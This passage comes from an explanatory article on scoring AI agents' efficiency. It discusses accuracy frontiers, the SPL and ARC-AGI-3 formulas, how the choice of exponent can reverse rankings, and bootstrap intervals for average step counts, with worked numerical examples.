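The first five models are all on the frontier when accuracy is compared with tool calls, but only Terra and Astra are when it is compared with tokens. Companies count tokens differently, but Terra and Sol are both from OpenAI, and Terra solved more tasks than Sol with slightly fewer tokens. Luck can also determine whether a model is on the frontier. Claude Sonnet 5.5, for example, solved only one more task than Gemini-4-Argon.

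A frontier doesn't produce a single winner, so some benchmarks use a formula instead. Many of these go back to success weighted by path length (SPL), which Anderson and colleagues proposed for robot navigation:

SPL = (1/N) × sum of S × L/max(P, L)

For each of N tasks, S is 1 for success and 0 for failure, L is the length of the shortest path, and P is the length of the path the robot took. A failure scores 0, and a success scores less the longer the detour. SPL handles agents A and B correctly because B's three extra successes can only raise its score.

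But very different agents can get the same SPL score. A robot that reaches half its goals by the shortest route gets 0.5, and so does one that reaches all of them by routes twice as long. Anderson and colleagues acknowledged that SPL is incomplete and encouraged researchers to report other measures with it. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) adds that the shortest path isn't always the fastest, and that SPL doesn't penalize pauses. Similarly, if a score counts only tool calls, an agent could generate 50,000 tokens of reasoning between two calls without lowering its score.

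SPL also needs a reference length. *Mine Odyssey* (2026), a set of 180 tasks in the game Minecraft, calculates one with a path-finding program, but both the reference and the agent's path are approximate. For a mathematics problem, there is usually no way to calculate the fewest possible steps.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) uses people as the reference. Its designers had ten members of the public try each game-like environment for the first time. For each level, they rank those who finished by number of actions and take a result slightly on the slow side of the middle when the number is even, such as the third of four or five. If that person took h actions and the agent took a, the agent's score for the level is:

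min(1.15, h/a)²

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. The text caps a level's score at 115%, but the formula squares the cap too, which allows 132%. Later levels count for more, with weights of 1 to 5, and an agent's score for an environment can't exceed the weighted share of levels it completed. An agent that matches the person on levels 1 and 2, takes twice as many actions on levels 3 and 4 and fails level 5 gets (1 + 2 + 0.75 + 1)/15, or 32%.

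The designers square the ratio because they think a linear score would be too generous to inefficient agents. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that squaring penalizes exploration, and an agent has to explore because nobody tells it the rules. But the people aren't told the rules either, so the comparison seems fair.

To save money, the testers stop an agent at five times the number of actions a human takes. They call the effect on scores negligible, since finishing a level at that point would earn only 4%. But an agent has to finish each level to reach the next, so stopping it could also keep it from reaching later levels where it would have been efficient.

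This score counts only actions that affect the environment, not reasoning or internal tool calls. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%, mentioned at the start, therefore means it needed about as few actions as a person. The score also excludes the run's $19,000 cost, since the leaderboard plots cost on a separate axis.

The choice of exponent can reverse a ranking. Suppose agent C solves nine of ten tasks but takes twice the reference number of steps, while agent D solves six in exactly the reference number:

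| Exponent on the step ratio | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy alone) | 90% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 60% |
| 1 (as in SPL) | 45% | 60% |
| 2 (as in ARC-AGI-3, without its level weights) | 22.5% | 60% |

The agents tie at an exponent of about 0.58. The right exponent depends on how much a user values three more solved tasks, so the data can't determine it. Someone who needs a difficult proof would choose C. Benchmark makers who publish a combined score should set the formula before they see the results and report accuracy and steps beside the score.

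### How uncertain an average step count is

Accuracy on 30 items is imprecise, and the average number of steps can be even less precise because a few very long runs can dominate it. Suppose an agent takes 4 steps on nine items, 6 on nine, 8 on nine, and 40, 60 and 80 on the last three. Its average is 11.4 steps, but without those three runs it would be 6.0. The standard deviation is 17.4 steps, so the standard error is 17.4/√30, or 3.2 steps.

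The usual 95% interval would be about 5 to 18 steps. It extends equally far in both directions, which doesn't suit such lopsided data. A bootstrap over items avoids that assumption:

1. List the number of steps for each of the 30 items.
2. Draw 30 items from the list at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
3. Calculate the average of this new set.
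4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 10,000 times and sort the averages.
5. Take the values that cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%.

Here the interval runs from about 6.1 to 18.3 steps. The lower end is close to 6 because about 4% of the new sets contain none of the three long runs. The same procedure gives an interval of 6 to 8 steps for the median. The median is much more stable, but it doesn't reflect the length of the long runs, which may account for most of the cost.

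The bootstrap interval is probably still too narrow, because resampling can't produce a run longer than 80 steps, and another 30 items might include one. The recorded lengths of any runs that the harness stopped are also too low. The tester can instead bootstrap the restricted mean, with every unsolved item counted at the step limit.

To compare two agents, the tester should draw the same items for both and record the difference each time. Liu, Tan and colleagues did this for tasks that both models had solved. GPT-6 Astra made 3.8 fewer calls than GPT-6.1 Terra, with an interval of 2.8 to 4.8. Kimi-K3.1-Pro made 2.8 fewer than Kimi-K3, but the interval ran from 0.04 to 5.3. Removing the 5% of tasks with the largest savings (about six of 127) shrank the difference between the Kimi models to 0.6 calls.

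If the items come in families, the tester should draw whole families. Zhang and colleagues did this for accuracy, because their 200 questions come from only 21 simulation set-ups. Step counts need the same treatment, since one awkward set-up can lengthen every run that uses it.
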